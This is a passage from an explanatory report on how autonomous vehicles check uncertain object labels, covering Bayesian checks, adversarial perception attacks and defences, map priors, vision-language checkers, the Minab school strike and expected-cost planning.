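The team then trained the checker on another detector's mistakes in the driving dataset KITTI. It now caught 95% of false pedestrian detections and 56% of false car detections, counting badly placed boxes as false. Of its alarms, 72% were justified for pedestrians and 81% for cars. The training improved the checker, but it may need retraining when engineers replace the detector whose mistakes it learned. Partly hidden objects remained difficult because a box containing half a car may be correct or misplaced.

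### What a failed check is worth

Even a good check rejects many true labels when most labels are true. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 labels, of which 20 are false, and a check rejects 90% of false labels and 3% of true ones:

| | Number | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| True labels | 980 | 29 | 951 |
| All | 1,000 | 47 | 953 |

The check finds nearly all the false labels, and only 0.2% of the labels it accepts are false. But 29 of the 47 labels it rejects are true. If the system deleted every object whose label failed, it would remove 29 correctly labelled objects from its model of the car's surroundings. Many of the other 18 would also be real objects, such as a pedestrian labelled "vehicle". When a label fails the check, the system should therefore keep the object and reconsider the alternative labels.

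Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. A failure is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30 times as likely for a false label as for a true one, so the odds that the label is right fall by a factor of 30. Suppose the "vehicle" label fails this check both for the object on the dark road and for the car in daylight, and that the failure is equally likely under each of the other classes:

| Class | Dark road, before | Dark road, after | Daylight, before | Daylight, after |
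|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Harmless debris | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

On the dark road, "bicycle" becomes the most probable label and the probability of a pedestrian more than doubles. In daylight, "vehicle" is still the most probable label, but the planner can no longer treat it as certain.

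Adding checks also adds false rejections. If each of six independent checks rejects 3% of true labels, about 17% of true labels (1 − 0.97⁶) fail at least one. A system that rejected a label after any single failure would reject more than 160 of the 980 true labels. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all six results avoids this, because five passes can outweigh one failure, but this works only if the checks really are independent.

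### A pickup towed backwards

A correct label can fail a motion test because the object is moving unusually. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the tow truck's right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

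According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software may have wrongly predicted the future motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and out of line with the vehicle in front. The report does not explain how the software made the prediction. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which Waymo had updated by January 12, 2024.

A vehicle's predicted and actual positions may differ because the prediction assumes that the vehicle moves along the line in which it points. Suppose a car is tracking a pickup that moves at 10 m/s with its body 20° out of line with its direction of travel. After half a second, the predicted position would be 2 × 5 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7 metres from the actual one. The discrepancy would recur for as long as the car tracked the pickup, and measuring the heading more accurately would not remove it.

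A check that compared each prediction with the next position could have caught an error like this within a second. If a prediction fails the check, the sensible response is to stop using the motion model and extend the object's observed path, at least until another model fits. The failure would not have meant that the pickup was absent or was not a vehicle.

Both cars ran software with the same defect, so the two collisions were not independent errors, just as the matching reports from the two Patriot batteries were not independent.

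### Shared causes of failure

A checker can fail for the same reason as the classifier it checks. The model that Engert and colleagues use is separate from the neural network, but both rely on the same radar. If echoes bounce off a wall and appear in the wrong place, they can cause the network to choose a wrong label and the model to appear to confirm it.

Bad weather can also make both the detector and the checker unreliable, so the check can fail when it is most needed. When Keser and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images, an ordinary version of their checker, a parts classifier, fell from 89% to 35% accuracy on people. A version with a filter that removes the effects of colour and lighting still reached 85%.

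In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, suppose fog caused 10 of the 20 false labels and also misled the checker, so that it rejected those 10 at the same 3% rate as true labels. The checker would catch 9 of the other 10 false labels but almost none of the 10 caused by fog. Its overall detection rate would fall from 90% to about 47%, and a test on clear days would not reveal the problem.

In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) require the components of their checker to have different weaknesses from the networks that detect and track objects. Like Keser and colleagues, they look for an object's parts, but they use networks that estimate a body's pose, which work differently from the detection and tracking networks. Using a different sensor would further reduce the chance that both fail for the same reason, since fog that blurs a camera image affects radar much less.

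### Images, patches and decoys

People can deliberately trick a classifier into giving a false label. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed that commercial driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye treated a flat image, or "phantom", as a real object even when it appeared for only a few milliseconds. Their defence uses four small neural networks to check the object's light, surroundings, surface and depth in the camera image. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms without a false alarm.

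Lidar tests depth more directly. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no surface at head or chest height, so the laser beams pass through the space that a real person's body would block. Checking how long the object persists also helps, since a real pedestrian does not appear from nowhere and vanish a few milliseconds later. Waiting longer makes this check more reliable but delays braking for a real person.

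False laser returns can deceive lidar itself. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the vehicles lidar detects with those predicted from earlier motion, and reports a 98% success rate in detecting faked cars. The method still needed work for smaller objects.

Other deceptions put a printed or displayed pattern, called a patch, on a real object to change its label. A depth test will not help because the object has real depth, but its motion may still be wrong for the new label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks for this mismatch. A small neural network estimates the object's class using only the positions and sizes of its bounding boxes in successive camera frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this estimate differs from the detector's label.

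PercepGuard needs about five frames to check a label. The paper gives this as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the test videos had only five frames per second, so five frames spanned most of a second. PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. It caught nearly every mislabelled car when the designer of the adversarial patch did not know about the check, and 86% when the designer knew and used the largest patch.

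The bounding boxes alone are ambiguous because a car keeping pace with the camera and a person standing in front of a parked camera car both barely move in the image. The camera car's speed resolves the ambiguity. If that car is travelling at 30 mph and the supposed person stays the same distance ahead, the person would have to be running at 30 mph.

With the car's own speed and the object's relative speed as extra inputs, PercepGuard caught 99% of informed deceptions in simulation. The 86% result came from real video, so the extra inputs may not account for all of the difference. In the same simulation, detection fell to 85% when the deceiver also falsified the car's speed sensor, and to 73% when the deceiver falsified the lidar too. In physical trials with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 deceptions.

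Later tests were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, reports an F1 score of 0.78 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for its own method. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deceptions caught, and a perfect score is 1. Muller and colleagues point out that PercepGuard does not account for attacks that falsify the motion as well as the label.

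*FlyTrap* (2025) confirms the problem for cameras that follow a moving target, a task PercepGuard was not built for. Against a deception designed to stay consistent over time, PercepGuard's detection rate dropped to 2.8%, below its usual false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm was no longer evidence of deception.

VOGUES checks that an object's parts match both its label and its track, which makes falsified motion harder to sustain. If a deception moves a pedestrian's box to one side, the head and legs don't move with it. VOGUES caught about 97% of deceptions, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. But it cannot detect a realistic fake object, because such an object has all the right parts in the right places. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of consistency test to detect wrong labels.

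Solid decoys are difficult for the same reason. A full-size dummy of a parked vehicle passes tests of size, depth, ground contact and visible parts, and its lack of motion is no evidence against it. To expose it, a classifier has to check a property that the maker did not copy, such as engine heat. In missile defence, that property can be weight. A decoy balloon and a heavy warhead travel together in space, but the balloon slows down much sooner once they reach the atmosphere. A defender who relies on this difference has to wait for it to appear, which leaves less time to intercept the warhead.

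Some deceptions aimed at cars now also produce plausible motion. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes fixed camouflage that looks different as the viewing angle changes, so the detector's bounding box shifts smoothly from frame to frame and the car brakes unnecessarily. According to the paper, sensor fusion and tests of physical consistency reduce the danger but do not remove the underlying weakness.

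## Checking a label against its surroundings and records

A dummy vehicle that passes every physical test may still be in an unlikely place, such as a ploughed field with no wheel tracks leading to it. An object's surroundings, or context, give evidence about its class that a close view of the object does not. A system can use context by taking a base rate for each class from a map, by applying logical rules about which labels can occur together, or by running a second model on the whole scene. All three methods favour usual objects over unusual ones, so they can mislabel an unusual object that is really there.

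### A base rate for each place

Pedestrians are rarer on a country road than outside a concert hall, and a map can tell the system which of these it is in. The system divides the training data's base rates out of the classifier's scores and multiplies by the local ones:

P(class | image, place) ∝ P(class | image) × P(class | place) / P(class | training data)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. Suppose the map places the object on the dark road at a crosswalk outside a railway station, where earlier drives found mostly people:

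| Class | Camera score | Share in training data | Share at this crosswalk | Product | Probability with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Harmless debris | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The image is the same, but the top label changes from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" because pedestrians are ten times as common at this crosswalk as in the training data.

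The formula assumes that objects of a given class look the same everywhere. If the image includes the crosswalk's stripes, and the network has learned to associate stripes with people, using the map counts the same evidence twice. Classifying a tight crop around the object reduces this problem.

Suppose 97% of objects on a motorway are vehicles, 2.4% are debris, 0.5% are bicycles and 0.1% are pedestrians. The same calculation then lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 0.12 to 0.003. If the object is the driver of a broken-down car, using the map has made the right label 40 times less probable. Uber's 2018 software used location even more rigidly, since it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk.

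### Rules about labels

Some detectors score each class separately, so one object can score 0.6 as a traffic light and 0.5 as a pedestrian. If the two scores are independent, the probability is 0.30 that the object is both, 0.30 that it is only a traffic light, 0.20 that it is only a pedestrian and 0.20 that it is neither. A rule that nothing can be both removes the first case. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.70 gives 0.43 for a traffic light, 0.29 for a pedestrian and 0.29 for neither.

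In general, for a combination of labels y, an image x and a set of rules K:

p(y | x, K) = q(y | x) × c(y) / Z

Here q is the network's own probability, c(y) is 1 if the rules allow the combination and 0 if they don't, and Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations. The rules can also connect labels for different things, such as "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car can move forward".

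Writing these rules in formal logic normally takes an expert. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether language models could do it from a description in ordinary English. The 18 tasks include two versions of BDD-OIA, which links road scenes to driving actions, and ROAD-R, which labels road users and their actions. The researchers then trained a classifier with the generated rules and compared it with one that used the experts' rules.

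The largest of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, reproduced the experts' rules exactly for both versions of BDD-OIA. The resulting classifiers did about as well as those using the experts' rules, with F1 scores of 0.59 against 0.58 on one version and 0.75 against 0.74 on the other. On ROAD-R, its rules did not match the experts', and F1 was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the experts' rules. Neither of the smaller models led to a working ROAD-R classifier. Labels can obey every rule and still be wrong, since F1 on ROAD-R was low even with the experts' rules.

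Overly strict rules can do more damage than overly loose ones. In a task with abstract shapes, one model's rules allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. In another task, two models wrote rules that allowed 1.75 times the correct number of combinations, and F1 fell by at most 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that a network can learn from its training data to avoid combinations that the rules wrongly allow. But if the rules forbid a valid combination, its probability is zero whatever the image contains, as with a class that a tracker has set to zero.

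This helps engineers decide what to make a hard rule. "A traffic light is not a pedestrian" is safe as a hard rule because it follows from what the words mean. "Pedestrians do not walk on motorways" only describes what usually happens, so it belongs in a base rate that evidence can outweigh.

### A second model that reads the scene

Nobody can write a rule for every odd arrangement of objects, but vision-language models can recognise some of the arrangements that rules miss because they have learned from vast numbers of images and texts. *STRIVE* (2025), a navigation method for indoor robots, uses one to recognise that a painting of a plant is a decoration. It also has the robot take a second look from a better viewpoint. A similar case on the road might be a truck carrying traffic lights, which a detector could mistake for working signals.

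Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a model of this kind as an observer that runs beside the main driving software once or twice a second. It can only raise an alarm, which hands control to a fail-safe system. The team used clips made for practising the hazard-perception part of the British driving test, and stored the model's weights at three levels of precision:

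| Precision | Hazards found, of 66 | False alarms, of 180 normal cases | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 51 | 84 | 59.8% | 0.49 s |
| 8-bit | 50 | 81 | 60.6% | 0.79 s |
| 4-bit | 7 | 18 | 68.7% | 0.44 s |

The 4-bit version was the fastest and had the highest accuracy, but it missed nearly 90% of the hazards. Its accuracy was high because most cases were normal and it seldom raised an alarm. The 16-bit version found 77% of the hazards, short of the team's target of 90%, and raised an alarm in 47% of normal cases. An alarm from the 16-bit version therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by only about 1.6 (0.77 / 0.47).

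A checker can also work on individual detections. In *VeriFuse*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a vehicle's detections of cars with a roadside unit's, and used a vision-language model to settle disagreements. The model is allowed to choose among candidate boxes, pick a small correction from a fixed list, or reject an object that only the roadside unit detected. In one example, the model's output rejected an object that the vehicle had detected, so the software ignored the rejection and kept the vehicle's box.

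On 544 test frames, this reduced false detections to 0.79 per frame, compared with 0.90 for a standard way of merging the two lists. When both methods were set to produce one false detection every two frames, it found 52% of the cars and the standard method found 47%. The average delay over a slow radio link was 1.1 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 22 metres. Lin and colleagues say this is too slow for hard real-time control. Their only class was "car", so they tested whether objects existed and where they were, but not whether the model could correct a class.

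Checking every object separately takes longer still. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), which compares ways of filtering a detector's output, reports that showing a second model a crop of each detection was accurate but slow, because each object needs its own call. Giving the model the objects' coordinates instead was fast but brittle.

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that was much too strict. LLaVA, an open model, listed the objects in each street image five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the first list with the other four. The checker accepted only 5 of 310 wrong lists, but it also accepted only 57 of the 690 lists that the team counted as correct. Responses took about six seconds on average.

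Those counts are hard to interpret because the paper reports elsewhere that only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists matched the image perfectly, so "correct" must have had a looser meaning in the checking test. Both models are also old now, but a newer one would not fix a flaw in the check's design. The check compares answers with one another, so if LLaVA misses the same cyclist five times, the lists still agree. Misses were more common than invented objects for all three models the team tested. GPT-4o overlooked 2,123 objects and invented 154. *BetterCheck* (2025), an earlier test on Waymo's images, also found that such models overlook real road users and report absent ones.

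### Does the checker use the image?

A second model adds evidence only if its answer depends on the scene. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no driving questions, with and without the picture. The models gave confident driving decisions even when the picture was blank. They did little better than chance on questions containing "not".

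On questions about pictures of bad weather and clear days, the best model was correct 78.3% of the time. Another model, Moondream, answered "yes" to 76% of the questions where "yes" was correct and 54% of those where it was wrong. Its "yes" is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 0.76 / 0.54 ≈ 1.4, compared with about 4 for the best model. Engineers can test any checker by replacing the image with a blank one, and if the checker still confirms the label, its confirmation carries no information.

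A checker that uses the image may still fail on the same cases as the system it checks. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) tested methods for checking whether two images show the same place. Of the false matches that vision-language models accepted, 99% had also passed conventional checks. The models therefore introduced few new false matches, but the two kinds of check were far from independent.

### Real objects in the wrong place

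*The Elephant in the Room*, a 2018 paper by Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, showed how much image classifiers rely on context. The researchers cut objects such as an elephant out of one photograph and pasted them into another. As they moved the elephant around a living room, detectors sometimes missed it or gave it another label, and its presence also changed the labels of other things in the room. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which may explain some of these results.

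Beery, Van Horn and Perona avoided that problem in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by using pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Their classifiers did very well on new pictures from the cameras used in training, but much worse on the same species at new locations.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions about whether an object was in a photograph, then asked about a different object in each photograph. The new object was either present but unexpected, such as a vehicle at a baseball field, or absent but expected, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. Four models had F1 scores between 96% and 100% on the original questions and about 60% on the new ones.

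A larger test with 2,000 questions suggests that size and visibility only partly explain why models missed unexpected objects. At every size, models found a smaller share of the unexpected objects than of the objects in an ordinary benchmark. GPT-5, for example, found 84% of the large unexpected objects, compared with 94% of the large objects in the ordinary benchmark. For small objects, the figures were 68% and 78%. The photographs show everyday scenes and few driving conditions, so the rates may differ on the road. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) likewise found that context helps models identify objects that suit the scene but hinders them with objects that don't.

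Across the 2,000 questions, GPT-5 detected 71% of the unexpected objects and correctly classified 89% of the absent ones as absent. A negative answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.29 / 0.89 ≈ 0.33, so it should reduce the odds that the object exists by a factor of about three. On the dark road, that would lower the probability of a pedestrian from 12% to about 4%, which is not enough to justify deleting the pedestrian.

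Li and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 600 questions about unexpected and missing objects, and its F1 rose from 79.6% to 82.8%. Nearly all the gain came from absent objects, whose presence the model correctly denied 90% of the time, up from 85%. The share of unexpected objects it found, which matters more for a car, rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

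Detectors can also produce more false alarms in new places. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a threshold meant to give one false detection per frame gave up to 3.08 at locations the detector had not seen. When a second model on the ground checked the detections, the overall rate was at most 1.6 times the target. For one of the detectors, though, the second model's effect on false detections could have been due to chance.

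### Limiting what context can do

One remedy is to let context raise an alarm but never clear one. The system calculates each dangerous class's probability with and without context and acts on the higher figure. Another is to cap the weight of context, for instance by never letting the map multiply or divide a class's score by more than two before rescaling. For the pedestrian on the dark road, these give:

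| Method | At the station crosswalk | On the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Full map prior | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| Map prior capped at a factor of two | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Higher of camera and full map prior | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Taking the higher figure protects the stranded driver and still uses the map at the crosswalk, but it causes more false alarms. If the map's base rates are right, only about 3 in 1,000 such objects on the motorway are people, yet the system treats each one as if it had a 12% chance of being a person. False alarms were also a problem for the observer that Runwal and colleagues tested, which would have triggered the fail-safe system in nearly half of the normal cases.

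An alarm-only design has worked better in one small test at sea. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a hazard-detection model on an autonomous ship caught every hazard and raised a false alarm in about 4% of normal images. An alarm starts a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the ship safe until a person takes over. But the team had edited the hazards into the images, and real ones may be harder to detect.

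A cap produces fewer false alarms but reduces the influence of context everywhere, including at the crosswalk, where relying on context was correct. Engineers can avoid an arbitrary cap by measuring the checker's errors on unusual objects and using the likelihood ratio, such as the factor of three for GPT-5's denials. This works only if the test contains enough unusual objects, because a test on ordinary scenes would make the denials look far more reliable than they are.

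Whichever other remedy it uses, the system should also store the label and scores obtained without context, which adds only a few numbers per object. If the map turns out to be wrong, or the object moves somewhere else, the tracker can start again from these scores. A large gap between the scores with and without context is also a useful warning, because it means that the object's appearance and its surroundings support different labels.

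The default for doubtful cases also matters. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), which presents a method for training visual reasoning models, instructs its GPT-5-mini checker to drop a detection when it is uncertain. That may be sensible for keeping training data clean, but in a car it would remove a pedestrian the checker was unsure about. VeriFuse has a safer default because the vehicle keeps its own detection whenever the check fails.

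### The school in Minab

Context can also come from a record of what a place is, but records go out of date. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them students.

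The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. A wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But US intelligence databases still listed the site as a military facility, officials told Bloomberg, as summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a sensor or an image classifier mistook the school for something else.

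The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. Someone had noticed the change, but the correct information was not in the database the planners used.

The officials also blame compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to US media reports relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence its software was at fault,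 according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Both accounts may be accurate, since Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while some of its users relied on a check it did not perform. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor adds that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Human approval is not an independent check if the reviewers rely on the same record that was used to select the target.

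These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

A database can allow for the age of its records. Suppose 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a check, the chance that a site has changed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%. Now suppose a recent satellite image shows a playground and a separate entrance, a combination found at half of converted sites but only 1% of military sites. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the probability of civilian use rises to about 84%. If the database treats the old record as certain, the probability of civilian use starts at zero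 and the image cannot raise it.

The site's surroundings would also have supported the wrong label, because most buildings beside a naval base are military and a school there is unusual. A checker that relied on the surroundings could therefore have confirmed the mistake.

The Decoder reports that AI is now supposed to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. Such a system could compare each record with recent images and search for notes in databases not connected to the main one. It would need access to both, because a model that reads only the main database would not detect the problem with an entry like the one for Minab. A false warning takes up some of an analyst's time, but a missed change can get people at the site killed if staff treat the absence of a warning as clearance to strike.

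## Choosing an action while the label is uncertain

Braking hard in traffic requires stronger evidence than issuing a warning about an old target record because, unlike a false warning, needless braking can injure someone. The rule of minimizing expected loss determines how much stronger the evidence must be, and a system can apply it before settling on a label.

### Least expected cost

For each possible action, the system multiplies the action's cost under each class by the probability of that class, then adds up the results:

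expected cost of an action = Σ P(class) × cost of the action if the object is of that class

It then takes the action with the lowest total. For the object on the dark road, let p be the probability of a pedestrian, and treat all the other classes alike for now. The costs here are invented and have no particular unit:

| Action | Cost if not a pedestrian | Cost if a pedestrian | Expected cost | At p = 0.12 |
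|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 1000p | 120 |
| Slow down | 5 | 55 | 5 + 50p | 11 |
| Brake hard | 30 | 1 | 30 − 29p | 26.5 |

The 5 is for lost time, and the 50 could stand for a 5% chance that the slowed car still hits the person. The 30 is for the jolt and the risk of a collision from behind.

Slowing down is the best action, although "pedestrian" is only the third most probable class. If p is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, continuing and slowing have the same expected loss when 1000p = 5 + 50p, or p ≈ 0.005. Slowing and hard braking have the same expected loss when 5 + 50p = 30 − 29p, or p ≈ 0.32. The car should slow down whenever p is between those two values. A planner that received only the label "vehicle" would in effect set p to zero and continue.

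The answer depends on the costs, and on which classes the engineers treat as equally bad to hit:

| Change to the example | Continue | Slow down | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 11 | 26.5 | Slow down |
| Hitting a pedestrian costs 10,000 | 1,200 | 65 | 26.5 | Brake hard |
| The object is closer, so the slowed car has a 20% chance of hitting a person | 120 | 29 | 26.5 | Brake hard |
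| Nobody is behind, so needless hard braking costs 8 | 120 | 11 | 7.2 | Brake hard |
| Cyclists count the same as pedestrians (p = 0.37) | 370 | 23.5 | 19.3 | Brake hard |
| The motorway map lowers p to 0.003 | 3 | 5.2 | 29.9 | Continue |

The choice between slowing and braking hard is fairly sensitive to p, but continuing is justified only if p is very low. Very low probabilities are the hardest to check. Among 1,000 objects with a true p of 0.005, five on average are pedestrians, and a test of that size could easily contain two or eight by chance.

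### A safe continuation for each hypothesis

A car seldom has to settle everything with one action, because it replans several times a second. Contingency planning takes advantage of this by looking for a first move that leaves a safe continuation under every hypothesis still open. *CoPlanner* (2025), which describes a motion planner for driverless cars, divides each plan at a branching time. Until then the car follows the same path in every plausible future, and afterwards its path depends on what has happened. The cost divides in the same way. With a branch for each class, weighted by probability, it is:

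cost of plan = cost of shared part + Σ P(class) × cost of that class's branch

Suppose the car on the dark road is travelling at 20 m/s, the object is 60 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres to stop. The shared first move determines how long it can put off the decision:

| First move | Latest moment to start braking hard | Speed at that moment | Distance left |
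|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 m/s | 1.6 s | 20 m/s | 29 m |
| Slow gently, at 2 m/s² | 2.5 s | 15 m/s | 16 m |

Slowing gently gains almost a second, or about nine more frames at ten frames per second. If the object turns out to be debris the car can safely pass, the car speeds up again, and if it is a pedestrian, the car can still stop. A real planner would brake somewhat earlier than these limits to allow for its own delays and errors in the measured distance.

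*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, contrasts this "proactive" approach with a "reactive" one, which switches to a fallback only after the system has observed or reliably inferred the problem. The review finds that engineers mostly handle internal faults, such as a failed sensor, reactively, while uncertainty about other road users increasingly calls for branching plans. Methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, but the evidence for methods that handle unfamiliar objects and misread scenes comes mainly from testing.

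A planner also needs a rule for dropping a branch. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an example, treating another driver's behaviour as settled once one outcome has a probability above 0.95. That threshold would be too low on the dark road. A 95% chance that the object is not a pedestrian leaves p at 0.05, where the expected loss is 50 for continuing and 7.5 for slowing. With these losses, the planner should keep the pedestrian branch until p falls to about 0.005.

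Their general formula minimises driving cost among the plans that stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the engineers choose to accept. It doesn't assign a cost to a collision. On the dark road, continuing has a 12% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and slowing has a 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6% chance. If ε is 1%, the car is allowed to slow down, but if ε is 0.1%, it has to brake hard. The formula accounts for a collision with the motorcyclist behind only if the engineers count that as unsafe too.

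Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, plan for road users the car cannot see at all. They cite three Waymo collisions from October 2023 to April 2024, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid the other road user. The resulting injuries were minor. Their method plans for both a hopeful future, in which nobody emerges from behind the obstruction, and every position that a hidden, rule-abiding road user could have reached. It keeps the hopeful plan only while a safe fallback exists for all of those positions.

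The planner also accounts for what the car will see on the way, including empty road. If the car sees that 30 metres of a side street are empty, a vehicle limited to 15 m/s needs at least two seconds to arrive from beyond that stretch. The car can then drive less cautiously without giving up the guarantee. The demonstration used one simulated scenario. The guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight, so it does not cover a visible pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

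A crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 shows the danger of planning around one forecast. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided with a passenger car, and nobody was hurt. At more than 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. If the other car stopped instead, the robotaxi's planned path could leave it unable to respond in time. As with Waymo's towed pickup, the error was in predicting movement, not in classifying the object. If the software had also planned for the other car to stop, the robotaxi might have had enough room. Zoox had updated all 270 affected vehicles by April 17.

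### Actions that gain information

Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to observe the object. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, uses the term active perception for actions a machine takes to resolve uncertainty that blocks a decision. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that a car cannot directly assess a road user who is out of range or behind an obstruction. A small sideways movement can be enough to bring a hidden road user into view. If the edge of a parked van is 10 metres ahead, moving half a metre sideways shifts the boundary of the hidden area by 2.5 metres at a distance of 60 metres.

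Another look is worth taking if its result could change the action. Suppose the car on the dark road can point a thermal camera at the object, and the camera reports a warm shape for 90% of pedestrians and 5% of other objects:

| Camera result | Chance of this result | Chance of a pedestrian afterwards | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm shape | 0.152 | 0.71 | Brake hard | 9.4 |
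| No warm shape | 0.848 | 0.014 | Slow down | 5.7 |

The average loss is 0.152 × 9.4 + 0.848 × 5.7 ≈ 6.3, compared with 11 without the camera. The look reduces the average loss by 4.7, so the car should take it if the delay and added risk would add less than that. A poor camera that reported a warm shape for 60% of pedestrians and 50% of other objects would move p only to 0.14 if it reported one and 0.10 if it didn't. The car should slow down in both cases, so that look would not reduce the average loss.

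The car can use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking, which is when the expected harm from another look outweighs the expected benefit. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* argues that information gathering needs a calibrated stopping rule, and that the planner has to weigh what it might learn against the risk of physical harm. For example, edging out past a parked truck gives a better view but puts the car's nose into traffic. The value of 4.7 holds only if the car can brake as effectively after the look as before it. On the dark road, if the car slows gently while it looks for 2.5 seconds, it can no longer stop in time.

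Many learned planners take the output of perception as given, according to the survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026). The survey describes choosing movements based on the view they will provide as a direction for future research. It also recommends accounting for prediction uncertainty in the plan, so that a robot can slow down or wait when uncertainty is high.

### Needless braking

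Caution can sometimes cause harm, though the examples so far show little of it. Zoox cars that braked suddenly without good reason contributed to four collisions, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury.

Zoox describes two of the collisions in its recall chronology. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the recall covered 258 vehicles and that one of the two faults it addressed concerned cyclists in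 or near an adjacent crosswalk.

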